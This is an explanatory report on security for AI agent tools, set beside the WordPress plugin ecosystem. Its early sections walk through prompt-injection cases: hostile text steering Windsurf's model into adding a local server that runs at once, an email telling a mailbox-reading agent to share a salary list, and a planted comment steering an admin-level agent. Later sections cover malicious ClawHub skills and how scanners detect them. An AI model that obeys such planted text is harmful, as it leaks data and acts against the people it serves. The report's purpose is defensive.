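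The WordPress record supports OX's position on defaults, although OX sells tools that detect this problem and "systemic vulnerability" is a strong name for a feature that works as documented. WordPress also gives developers a way to check each request and relies on them to use it, and broken access control became the most exploited kind of flaw. GitHub's product withstood OX's tests, so a careful developer can get this right, but many others evidently did not. OX also suggested that the kits refuse unchecked commands unless the developer switches on a "dangerous mode". That would preserve the flexibility Anthropic wants and protect developers who never thought about the issue. It wouldn't confine a running server, so a company that lets its agents use local servers needs a sandbox whichever side it agrees with.

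### How one tool's text can misuse another tool's access

In one of OX's cases, hostile text could lead the model in Windsurf, an AI-assisted program for writing code, to edit the file that lists local servers, and the new entry then ran at once. The attack didn't involve a settings page, and according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, the developer didn't have to click or approve anything. OX names several similar programs as vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one in which the attack needed no action by the user. Both the file editor and the part of Windsurf that starts servers were working normally.

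The same thing can happen with ordinary connectors. Suppose an agent can read a company's support mailbox and can also search and share its files. A stranger emails the mailbox, asking the agent to find the latest salary list and share it with an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, the salary list leaves the company. Every check passes because both connectors' tokens are valid and each request is within the permitted scopes.

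Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own. A permission check determines only whether the agent may make a given call. Catching the theft would require knowing where the instruction to make the call came from, and a model's input doesn't reliably carry that information, because the user's request, a tool description and a stranger's email all arrive as text. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the failure to distinguish instructions from input as a separate threat from missing access control.

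Per-tool permissions are still useful because they limit the damage. If the file connector can't share outside the company, the email fails however persuasive it is. Read-only defaults also limit damage, but less than the name suggests. The salary list is confidential, so reading it is already part of the harm, and a tool that only fetches web pages can send information out in the addresses it requests. Under the protocol, a server can mark its own tools as read-only, but applications should not rely on the mark unless they trust the server.

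It is better to approve tools in combination than one at a time. The programmer Simon Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private information, reads text from strangers and can send something out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. For example, a company could let one agent read the support mailbox and another handle salaries, with no way to pass data between them. This makes the agents less convenient, because much of their appeal is that they can work across accounts, and it doesn't prevent other harms such as deleting files.

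Where a task requires the full combination, the remaining defence is to have a person confirm consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Confirmation made the difference between Windsurf and its competitors, but it will stop helping if the agent asks constantly. A sandbox reduces the number of requests because the agent can work freely inside it and ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing Claude Code cut the number of prompts in its own use by 84%. The remaining prompts should show the actual recipient and content, because if the model writes the description, the text that misled the model may also mislead the person.

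### What an agent may do on a WordPress site

WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, which lets the core program and plugins register functions in a standard form. Each function, called an ability, has a name, a description of its inputs and outputs, the code that does the work, and a permission check that runs first. The MCP Adapter makes abilities available to agents, but its default server exposes only those marked as public when registered. The three abilities that come with WordPress are read-only and return information about the site, the current user and the server's software.

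An agent connected through the adapter acts as a logged-in WordPress user, so what it can do depends largely on the account it uses. Suppose a site's plugins have registered an ability for each task below, and each ability checks the capability that WordPress uses for that task. A contributor is a user who can write drafts but not publish them.

| Task | Capability | Agent with a contributor account | Agent with an administrator account |
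|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a post | `edit_posts` | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a post | `publish_posts` | No | Yes |
| Delete other people's posts | `delete_others_posts` | No | Yes |
| Change site settings | `manage_options` | No | Yes |
| Create a user | `create_users` | No | Yes |
| Install a plugin | `install_plugins` | No | Yes |

Suppose the agent reads a visitor's comment that contains a planted instruction. With the contributor account, the worst result in the table is a bad draft, which an editor will see before the public does. If the agent has the administrator account instead, the comment could lead it to add a new administrator or install a new plugin, which can do anything.

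The WordPress Developer Blog sensibly recommends a dedicated user with limited capabilities, especially on live sites, and read-only abilities for servers open to the internet. Its sample configurations are meant for testing, but they all log in as an administrator, and people copy samples. Over the internet, the default login is an application password. This is a separate password for one program, but it carries all the rights of its user. It has no scopes to narrow those rights, so an owner who wants to restrict an agent has to create a user with fewer of them.

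The default server also makes confirmation harder because an agent runs every ability through a single tool, `mcp-adapter-execute-ability`. If an AI application remembers approvals by tool, a user who clicks "always allow" for reading the site's name has also allowed the agent to delete posts. A developer can avoid this by building a custom server that presents each ability as its own tool.

The Abilities API also leaves the old weakness of plugins in place. A plugin's developer writes the permission check and can write one that allows every call. The blog warns against this for destructive actions, but WordPress doesn't prevent it. The check restricts who can call the ability but doesn't limit the plugin's own code.

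Some tools bypass these checks entirely. *WordPress MCP*, an assessment by the ClawHub directory, covers a third-party skill for administering WordPress sites. The skill documents tools for creating users, issuing refunds, rewriting plugin files and running any command on the database. The database tool can bypass WordPress's permission checks because WordPress stores roles and capabilities in the database. All 64 malware scanners that examined the skill found it clean, and there is no known evidence that they were wrong. ClawHub advises installing the skill only to let an agent administer the site. It recommends using the least powerful token available, switching off the database and file-editing tools on live sites, and requiring a person's approval for any action that is public, destructive or financial.

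## Reviewing a tool before it is listed

Sandboxes and narrow permissions reduce the harm a bad tool can do, but a directory can also try to keep bad tools out. WordPress.org has a person review every new plugin. ClawHub, the directory of skills for the OpenClaw agent, started with almost no checks, and attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in about a week.

### How WordPress.org reviews a new plugin

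Since September 2024, WordPress.org has started its review of each submission with an automated tool called Plugin Check. According to the WordPress Plugins Team, authors get advice on fixing any failures before a person looks at the plugin. The tool searches for problems such as banned functions, database queries that bypass WordPress's own functions, and missing nonces (tokens that show a request came from one of the site's own pages). Authors can also run the tool themselves before they submit.

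A reviewer then runs the WordPress Plugins Team's internal scanner, which searches for hundreds of possible issues, and confirms or dismisses each one it flags. According to the team's *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2025), the team has added AI to this scanner and concentrated on speeding up repetitive work, such as checking that a plugin's name doesn't clash with an existing one, that it uses brand names properly and that the submitter owns it.

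The reviewer emails the confirmed problems to the author, checks the corrected version, and repeats this until the plugin is fit to approve. In 2025 the team carried out over 58,000 reviews of 12,713 plugins, or more than four per plugin. The team got no reply from the author for nearly 39% of the plugins. It approved 5,415 of the 7,882 that continued, or about 69%.

The review covers only the version submitted. The WordPress Plugins Team's *Automated security review for plugin releases* acknowledges that a later version can introduce a flaw or malicious code. A stricter initial review would not have stopped the buyer of the Essential Plugins collection. The review also misses some accidental flaws. Researchers find thousands a year in WordPress plugins, although some of those plugins never went through WordPress.org and some of the flaws were introduced in updates.

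### What happened when AI multiplied the submissions

From 2022 to 2024, WordPress.org received 100 to 150 new plugins a week. The figure passed 300 by the end of 2025 and 500 by March 2026, and reached about 700 in May. The plugin review team regards AI as a main cause. As submissions grew in 2025, the average number of issues per plugin fell and the approval rate rose.

The queue for a first review grew from about 300 plugins at the start of February 2026 to 580 at the end of the month. It peaked near 1,050 in mid-April and was empty within a few weeks. The team carried out nearly 3,000 first reviews in May, compared with around 1,100 in May 2025.

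The WordPress Plugins Team credits three new reviewers and its existing members with clearing the review queue. The team appealed for help in March and the new reviewers started in early April, but training takes about two months. The queue cleared while they were still learning, so the experienced reviewers and their tools probably did much of the work. The team says AI-assisted checks helped it handle the volume, but people are still needed for judgement calls and conversations with plugin authors.

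It was also a narrow success. At 700 a week, about 3,100 plugins arrive each month, roughly as many as the team handled in its busiest month ever. By June the queue was growing again, and the team was recruiting a second group.

"Volunteer" is a slightly misleading word for these reviewers. According to the team's list of sponsors, seven companies supported at least 12,300 new plugin reviews in 2025, about 97% of the plugins reviewed that year. Three of them (Awesome Motive, SiteGround and Hostinger) account for more than four-fifths. Sponsors also pay for the team's heavy use of AI. WordPress.org can review every plugin because companies that earn money from WordPress lend it staff. A new directory probably can't rely on unpaid enthusiasts to do the same job.

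Even with sponsors, it takes time to add reviewers. A reviewer needs technical knowledge, some tact and enough trust to be given wide access, and recruiting and training the first group took from March to June. Submissions can double in less time than it takes to organise another round of recruitment. The easiest improvement may be to stop using reviewers' time on authors who have lost interest. In 2025 the team reviewed about 4,900 plugins whose authors never replied. A directory could send the automated report first and assign a reviewer only once the author has answered it.

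None of this would have been enough for ClawHub. It grew by about 16,000 skills a month, from 2,857 at the start of February 2026 to 67,453 at the end of May. That is more than five times what the WordPress reviewers handled in their record month.

### The campaign against ClawHub

According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could freely upload skills to ClawHub. Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* dates the first wave of the attack to 27–29 January 2026, when at least 14 malicious skills appeared. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. At about that time, Koi finished auditing the whole ClawHub directory and attributed 335 skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

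The attackers chose subjects that people were likely to search for. Koi lists 111 skills for cryptocurrency users and 57 for summarising or downloading YouTube videos. Another 28 were disguised as automatic updaters, and 29 had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

Each skill came with professional-looking documentation that listed, under prerequisites, a helper program to install first. This program was malware. On Windows it recorded keystrokes and could steal passwords and keys. On a Mac it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. VirusTotal (2026), a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, points out that many legitimate skills also have users paste in a command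 or download a program, so the instruction didn't look strange. An agent with permission to run commands might also install the program itself, assuming that this was part of its task.

The six other malicious skills that Koi found worked differently. Two, for a betting market, appeared to do what they advertised but contained a backdoor that gave an outsider control of the computer during ordinary use. Three offered a fake login tool to cryptocurrency traders. The last was a weather skill that sent the agent's configuration file to a stranger.

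The attack continued after Koi published its findings, and by mid-February the malicious skills included fake security scanners. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 skills from only 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677, according to VPN Central. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) later gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 569 of them to two accounts. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions, so the number of victims is uncertain.

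ClawHub could have slowed this attack by limiting uploads from new accounts, without having to understand any of the skills. With a limit of ten uploads for each new account, 12 accounts could have listed at most 120 skills. The attackers would have opened more accounts, but that takes effort, even though ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account.

### The checks ClawHub added

OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review so many skills in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*. They first responded in early February by adding a button for users to report a skill, then added VirusTotal scanning later that month.

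ClawHub bundled each skill into a file, computed its fingerprint and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no AI analysis of the file, ClawHub uploaded the whole bundle, and a Gemini model described what the instructions and scripts did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The first scan ran after publication, so skills were not yet checked before they were listed. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and warned that a skill using plain language to make an agent misbehave wouldn't match any virus signature.

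In June 2026 ClawHub began checking skills before publication instead of after. An AI agent called ClawScan now reviews the results of several scanners, along with each skill's origin and moderation history, and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. One of the scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its actual behavior.

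The scanners flagged few of the same skills, although OpenClaw had expected them to agree on most. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the 67,453 skills in the directory, VirusTotal flagged 8% and ClawHub's own rules flagged 7%, but all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before reaching its own verdict, so these counts are only weak evidence that VirusTotal is better at detecting malicious skills.

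ClawScan also classified 25,504 skills, 38% of the directory, as suspicious. OpenClaw is right that many useful skills are powerful without being malicious. But users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of all skills, as they did with permission warnings.

The evidence that scanning reduced the number of malicious skills is encouraging but weak. The share of ClawHub skills that were malicious fell from about 12% at the start of February to 0.3% at the end of May, but the two counts used different methods. Some of the fall may also be due to Koi's removal list, or to attackers moving on after the publicity.

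Unit 42 searched ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing software using the same kind of fake prerequisite as the original campaign. A third was left over from the early attacks. The security company JFrog had described it publicly in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it. The other two were financial schemes. One answered questions about banks and brokers with links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other pooled cryptocurrency from many agents so that its operator could profit from launching a token. ClawHub deleted all five when Unit 42 reported them. Five is few for a directory of that size, but Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, and its search ended before ClawHub started checking skills ahead of publication.

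By November 2026 the audit had changed again. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's own analysis, but no longer includes VirusTotal. ClawHub also rejects skills containing a type of compiled file that A.I.G can't yet inspect. This rule is sensible and closely resembles WordPress.org's requirement that plugin code be readable.

### Proving a name and inspecting behaviour

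Directories check who is publishing a tool and what it does before listing it. The official MCP Registry concentrates on the publisher. According to Model Context Protocol, the name of a server published by the GitHub user alice must begin with `io.github.alice`, and only someone who controls example.com can publish a server whose name begins with `com.example`. These rules stop a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain, but they don't prevent alice from publishing malware under her own name or a fraudster from registering a domain that looks like the bank's.

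The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive". After listing, its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. This is reasonable for a registry that supplies other directories, as long as those directories inspect the servers. A company that lets its agents install anything in the official registry is wrongly treating verification of a server's name as a review of the server.

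Anthropic's directory adds an automated policy scan, and reviewers test its "Verified" connectors. But a test of a remote server shows only how the server behaved at the time.

| Directory | What the publisher must show | Check on the tool before listing | Does a person review it before listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress.org | Ownership of the plugin and proper use of brand names | Plugin Check, internal scanner and code review | Always |
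| ClawHub, January 2026 | A GitHub account more than a week old | Little or none | No |
| ClawHub, November 2026 | An account in good standing | Scanners and an AI verdict | Not routinely |
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Format of the entry only | No |
| Anthropic, "Community" connectors | A paid plan | Automated policy scan | No |

WordPress.org is the only one of these that routinely has a person review the tool itself before listing it. Verifying a publisher's name is still useful, because it makes a ban harder to evade and lets users tell a company's own connector from an imitation. But ClawHavoc depended mostly on useful-sounding skills from unknown accounts, and a name check would have confirmed only who had opened those accounts.

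### How well detectors recognise malicious skills

If people can't read every skill, review depends heavily on software that scans them. Guo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these scanners. Real malicious skills mostly resemble one another, so the team added 3,214 written by a language model to the 703 it had collected. The generated skills covered 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and placement within the skill. The team ran each generated skill in an isolated container and kept it only if the attack showed up in the system's activity or a second model judged the attack to be real. With 27 examples from existing test suites, this made 3,944 malicious skills. The harmless set was 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

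| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most of the attacks also flagged a large share of the harmless skills. Scanners that use language models read a skill's instructions and scripts together and try to infer the author's intent. This catches many attacks, but it also flags harmless skills that install programs or ask for credentials. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely flag harmless skills, but they miss most of the artificial attacks.

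VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills, four times its rate on the full set. Most of those skills deliver malware through a fake prerequisite, which VirusTotal detects well. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills whose main purpose was stealing credentials. A directory that had tested VirusTotal on the February campaign would have wrongly concluded that the scanner was sufficient.

Both of VirusTotal's good results may also overstate its accuracy a little. The team found many of the real malicious skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had probably seen them already. The harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal, so VirusTotal was unlikely to flag many of them.

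Several detectors were worse at catching attacks in written instructions than attacks in code. A.I.G caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those made purely of text. Only 12 of the 703 real skills were written to change the agent's goals, identity or rules, so this weakness has mattered little so far. Attackers have less reason to use such methods while fake prerequisites still work. Guo and colleagues tried 11 older scanners designed for ordinary software packages or for prompt injection, and each one either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged most of the harmless ones.

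Newer research detectors check whether a skill's behavior fits its purpose. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts every sensitive operation from a skill's instructions, scripts and settings, then traces how data passes between them. In the paper's example, the instructions tell the agent to prepare a troubleshooting bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the result. Each step could be innocent on its own, so the detector can identify the theft only by connecting them.

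On a test set of 200 real skills, this detector had an F1 score of 0.93 and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious skills that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, so a perfect detector scores 1. When this detector used other language models, it scored as low as 0.76.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to run on a directory's own machines. Fixed rules first collect suspicious behaviour from the skill. A small language model then infers from the skill's description what access it should need (a skill that deploys software needs the network, while one that edits documents may not) and judges the evidence against that. The detector scored 0.905 on the set built by Guo and colleagues, slightly above Sentry's 0.886. It scored 0.966 on another benchmark and 0.807 on a set built around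 malicious skills that researchers had confirmed in public directories. It took between 19 and 29 seconds per skill, so computing time is unlikely to prevent a directory from using it.

F1 scores from tests like these can mislead a directory operator because malicious skills make up about half of the largest test set but well under 1% of a normal directory. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, as at ClawHub, only about one in 80 of Sentry's alarms would be correct. ClawHub was adding about 16,000 skills a month in the spring of 2026, so Sentry would raise roughly 3,700 false alarms monthly. Checking them all by hand would take more reviews than the WordPress team completed in its record month. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since popular skills tend to be powerful and may set off more alarms than average.

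The most useful result for an operator comes from outside the test sets, where Wang and colleagues ran their detector on 150,108 skills from seven public directories. It flagged 620, and the team confirmed 400 of them as malicious. At that flagging rate, ClawHub would have had fewer than 70 flagged skills to read each month, which one or two people could manage. It is unknown how many malicious skills the detector missed among the other 149,488, so the result supports giving reviewers a short list but not describing the remaining skills as safe.

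## Checking who controls a publisher's account

WordPress.org's reviewers approve a plugin once, and after that its safety depends largely on who controls the publisher's account. Some attackers have bought plugins from developers who wanted to move on, and others have logged in with developers' stolen passwords. Either way, the attacker inherits the plugin's good reviews and can send updates to every site that runs it. Researchers call this a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through a publisher or delivery channel they already trust.

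### Buying a trusted plugin

In 2017 a buyer using the name "Daley Tias" paid $15,000, or about 7.5 cents per installation, for Display Widgets, a plugin with about 200,000 installations. The buyer used it to inject spam for payday loans. The same buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins, according to Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*.

The Essential Plugin case was much larger, and it began as an ordinary business sale. Three developers in India had built more than 30 free plugins since about 2015, first as WP Online Support and later as Essential Plugin. By late 2024 their revenue had fallen by 35–45%, and one of them listed the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online companies. A buyer known only as "Kris", who had a background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling, bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025.

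A new WordPress.org account called `essentialplugin` appeared on 12 May 2025, and the sellers' account made its last changes that week. The new account made its first commit (a change saved to a plugin's repository) on 8 August. The release added 191 lines to a module that had collected usage statistics for years, though the release notes described a compatibility check with the latest version of WordPress. The new lines let the buyer's server make the site run any function it named.

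The buyer left this backdoor unused for eight months. Anyone could have read the code in that time, but apparently nobody who saw the backdoor reported it. On 5 and 6 April 2026 the buyer's server began sending malware to the sites. The malware showed spam links and fake pages to Google's crawler and normal pages to everyone else, so owners who visited their own sites saw nothing wrong. WordPress.org permanently closed all 31 of the account's plugins on 7 April and forced an update the next day, but this did not clean sites the attacker had already altered.

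InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* credits the discovery to Austin Ginder, the founder of Anchor Hosting. But Ginder's account starts with a warning that the WordPress.org plugin team had placed in the dashboard of a client's site, so the team already knew the code was dangerous. Ginder then used hundreds of saved copies of the plugin to work out when the backdoor arrived, and connected it with the sale.

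It is unclear how many sites were exposed. InfoQ and Shield Security's *ShieldNotes 104* both give 400,000 combined installations, but *ShieldNotes 104* puts the number of sites with the plugins active at just over 20,000. A news summary, Particle News' *WordPress Pulls Dozens of Plugins After Backdoor Pushes Malware*, attributes the larger number to the vendor's advertising and the smaller one to directory data. This is plausible, and it would make 400,000 a poor estimate of the sites at risk. But 20,000 may be too low, since The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that each of 26 affected plugins had thousands of active installations. The number can't be checked in the directory now because closed plugins stop reporting their installations.

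A week before the Essential Plugin report, Ginder had described a similar attack through Widget Logic, another trusted plugin that turned malicious under a new owner.

Some hostile publishers open their own accounts instead of buying existing plugins. Anchor Hosting traced 44 plugins and 19 WordPress.org accounts to one operator, active since 2013 and linked to a website-security brand called SiteGuarding. WordPress.org closed the operator's first 27 plugins in 2020. Several new accounts appeared within weeks, and some stayed idle for years before publishing anything harmful. A minimum account age, such as the week that ClawHub required, would not stop an operator willing to wait that long. Anchor Hosting connected the accounts through shared servers and copies of the same backdoor, and a directory could look for these too.

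Banning plugin sales would be a poor solution because developers lose interest, and an unmaintained plugin is also a security risk. Many sales cause nothing worse than annoyance. For example, the new owners of WP User Avatar, which had 400,000 users, turned it into a full membership system overnight.

### The password thefts of June 2024

On 24 June 2024 Wordfence learned that Social Warfare, a plugin for sharing pages on social media, contained malware, and it soon found four more infected plugins. The malware created administrator accounts and added spam and cryptocurrency-stealing scripts to web pages. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024) estimates that about 35,000 sites could have been affected. WordPress.org found that the attacker had logged in to five developers' accounts with passwords leaked from other services.

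The attacker seems to have taken whatever accounts those passwords opened. The plugins were unrelated, and most were abandoned or had gone years without a real update. One, Blaze Widget, had ten active installations and had not changed in four years. About four months before the attack, someone made a commit labelled "recon" to its repository, and Wordfence suspects that the attacker used the plugin for practice. A directory could have caught this by requiring new proof of identity whenever an account was used again after years of inactivity.

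The attack spread before WordPress.org forced developers to reset their passwords. Wordfence's *3 More Plugins Infected in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* raised the total to eight plugins and up to 116,000 sites. WordPress.org already offered two-factor login, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But it did not require developers to use it.

### What the two-factor rule covers

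Within months, WordPress.org made two-factor login mandatory for plugin and theme authors. Its September 2024 announcement, *Upcoming Security Changes for Plugin and Theme Authors on WordPress.org*, set a start date of 1 October. But The Next Web reported in 2026 that developer accounts had no such requirement, and InfoQ repeated the claim.

Both outlets were wrong about the rule, but the mandatory second factor protects only the login to the WordPress.org website. WordPress.org said that, for technical reasons, it could not apply two-factor login to the code repositories. Developers push code with a separate commit password, which they generate on their WordPress.org profile, and anyone who has that password can push code without a second factor.

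The separate commit password is still an improvement. Developers used to commit with their ordinary account password, which they might also have used elsewhere. They are much less likely to reuse a long, generated one, so thieves should now rarely succeed with reused passwords, as they did in 2024. But developers who publish releases through automated scripts have to store the commit password with those scripts, where a thief may find it.

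It is also unclear how firmly WordPress.org applied the login rule to existing accounts. In *Changeset 14070* (2024), a WordPress.org developer who posts as dd32 set the site to remind authors every two days and to limit their login sessions to two days until they complied. On 1 October, in *Plugin Check and 2FA Now Mandatory For New Plugin Submissions* (2024), the plugin team declared two-factor login required for all owners and committers (people who can push code to a plugin). The post says this means an account needs two-factor login to submit a new plugin, and "encourages" everyone else to turn it on. Developers who had stopped logging in would not have seen the reminders, and the 2024 attacker had mostly exploited neglected plugins.

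Attackers have apparently taken over developers' accounts since then. In July 2026, someone added a backdoor to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, which had about 20,000 active installations. Wordfence (2026) concluded that an attacker had probably gained the developer's commit access. On 22 November, someone put a different backdoor into six plugins from the developer WP Connect, which were running on more than 3,600 sites. A Wordfence researcher quoted in *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (The Hacker News, 2026) considered a compromised account much more likely than a dishonest developer. WordPress.org stopped both sets of releases before its update service distributed them.

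These cases show that the 2024 rule didn't end account theft. Two-factor login may not have failed, because a stolen commit password would have been enough in both cases and neither report explains how the attacker got in. No one can count the thefts that the rule prevented. The lesson for a new directory is to require a second factor for publishing as well as for website login.

WordPress.org has an optional feature, release confirmation, that comes close to this. When someone prepares a new version, every committer gets an email naming the person who made it, and one of them has to confirm the release before it goes out. A thief who has only the commit password can't confirm it. In 2024, three years after the feature appeared, Wordfence suspected that a fair number of developers weren't using it. An agent tool directory could make confirmation compulsory from the start, at least for tools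 with many users.

In the WP Connect case, one compromised account was apparently enough to alter six plugins. Giving each tool its own publishing credential would limit the damage if one were stolen, but a thief who controlled the whole account could still create new ones.

### What WordPress.org checks when a plugin changes hands

Login security doesn't stop a malicious buyer, because a plugin's new owner is authorized to log in. Under the rules in *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*, the owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users can transfer it by adding the new owner as a committer and pressing a button. For a larger plugin, the owner has to email the plugin team with a reason and the new owner's username. The team may delay or refuse the transfer if the plugin is critical to WordPress.org or the email doesn't seem to come from the owner. Ginder's claim after the Essential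 Plugin attack that WordPress.org had no mechanism to flag or review ownership transfers is therefore a little too strong.

This is a sensible way to stop a thief from transferring a plugin. It is much less useful against a dishonest buyer, because it mainly confirms that the seller agrees to the transfer, as a seller does in any sale. mySites.guru, which sells website management tools, says the process used to transfer Essential Plugin worked as intended but was not designed to address this threat.

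A stricter rule applies to "featured" plugins, which WordPress shows first to anyone adding a plugin, and to official "beta" plugins. Since April 2022, their owners have been unable to transfer them or to add or remove committers. The plugin team wrote in *Featured Beta Plugins Now Limit Changes* (2022) that it wanted to prevent abuse if such a prominent plugin went to someone malicious. But the rule covered only about 0.04% of the directory. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* counted nine featured and 15 beta plugins out of more than 59,000. Most of the featured ones belonged to the WordPress project or to Automattic, Mullenweg's company, and were unlikely to be sold anyway.

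In early 2026 WordPress.org started rotating new plugins into the featured list, so its rule against changing a featured plugin's committers began to affect ordinary developers. Many didn't understand why they could no longer manage their own teams, according to *Featured plugins can't change committers* (dd32, 2026). WordPress.org relaxed the rule on 16 March with *Changeset 14718* (2026), which lets owners of these plugins manage committers again and copies the plugin team into the email about each addition. Owners still need the team's help to close or transfer a featured plugin.

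The relaxation matters because an attacker can push code as a committer without owning the plugin. An owner could sell a featured plugin by adding the buyer as a committer, without ever requesting a transfer. The plugin team would now get an email, but only after the buyer had access. A short delay before a new committer's rights took effect would give the team time to read that email, without making honest developers ask for permission.

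### Telling users, and checking the new owner's first release

Site owners still get almost no sign that a plugin has been sold. *Can You Trust an Acquired WordPress Plugin?* (2026) points out that its name, reviews and place in the dashboard can all stay the same. In late 2020, a site maintainer, ianatkins, asked WordPress.org to announce each new owner on the plugin's page and in the dashboard. The request, *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*, is still open. A member of the plugin team liked the idea but expected it to catch "MAYBE half" of the changes. WordPress.org records changes to the owner account and the list of committers, but when somebody buys a whole company, the account goes with it and the records stay the same.

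The Essential Plugin sale was in the half that WordPress.org could have detected, because a new account took over the plugins. But if a notice had told users that the plugins had moved from `wponlinesupport` to `essentialplugin`, most would probably have thought it was a routine account change, since the original developers had been trading as Essential Plugin since 2021.

Notices would be more useful to people who look after many sites, and to security companies deciding which updates to read closely. A public log of ownership changes would serve both groups without adding a warning that everyone else would ignore. The log could also include indirect clues, such as changes to a publisher's website or email domain, which ianatkins suggested watching. The registration of Essential Plugin's domain changed to a new name in Zurich on 30 August 2025, three weeks after the backdoor was added and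 seven months before the buyer used it.

mySites.guru also proposes a mandatory code review of a new owner's first commit. That would have put a reviewer in front of exactly the right 191 lines. The trouble is that a buyer who knew about the rule could publish something harmless first. Some attackers already work this way: one of the plugins that Anchor Hosting traced to the SiteGuarding operator was clean when it launched in 2025 and gained its remote-control code that December. It would be better to apply extra scrutiny to every release in the first year or so after a sale. A determined buyer could outlast that too, but would have to leave the money tied up for longer.

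Checking who controls each publisher's account would have been a lot of work for a small team of volunteers in 2020. WordPress.org now puts every release through an automated security review, which makes a separate check less necessary. The WordPress Plugins Team describes the same process for all releases, with no stricter threshold for new owners. Since WordPress.org already records when an owner account changes, it could presumably add a stricter threshold with little effort.

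| Measure | In force at WordPress.org in late 2026? | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Yes, though its enforcement on old accounts is unclear | A stolen commit password |
| Separate commit password | Yes | Theft from a developer's computer or publishing script |
| Team approval of transfers | Only for larger, featured and beta plugins | A dishonest buyer with a willing seller |
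| Team approval of new committers | No; the team had this power over featured and beta plugins until March 2026 and now only gets an email | An owner who adds a hostile committer |
| Notice to users of a new owner | No | Sale of a whole company with its account |
| Extra review of a new owner's releases | No | A buyer who waits until it ends |

### Changes of control over agent tools

None of these measures would have caught one attack that has already happened through an agent tool. In September 2025 Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send messages through the commercial email service Postmark, was stealing email. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm, the main public service for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected. The next one added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer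 controlled. Koi put the server's downloads at about 1,500 a week.

As far as anyone knows, nobody had bought or stolen the account. The same publisher built up trust and then abused it, so two-factor login and transfer notices would have made no difference. Narrow permissions would not have helped much either, because the tool's purpose was to send email through Postmark. A review of the new version would have had a good chance of catching the change, since one added line with an unexplained recipient is easy to spot. The developer also benefited because npm let someone outside Postmark take the obvious name for the tool.

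The MCP Registry ties each name to a GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger could not have listed a server under Postmark's domain. The same rule gives some protection when a tool changes hands, because a buyer who takes only the server has to list it under a new name, whereas a WordPress plugin keeps its slug whoever owns it. But someone who buys the whole company gets its domain and keeps the old name, and a stranger could also take over the name by registering the domain after it expires. The WordPress team said it could not see changes like these. They may be the usual kind of ownership change for connectors, because established companies run many connectors under their own domains. A directory should therefore require publishers to report a sale and should watch for changes in who has registered their domains.

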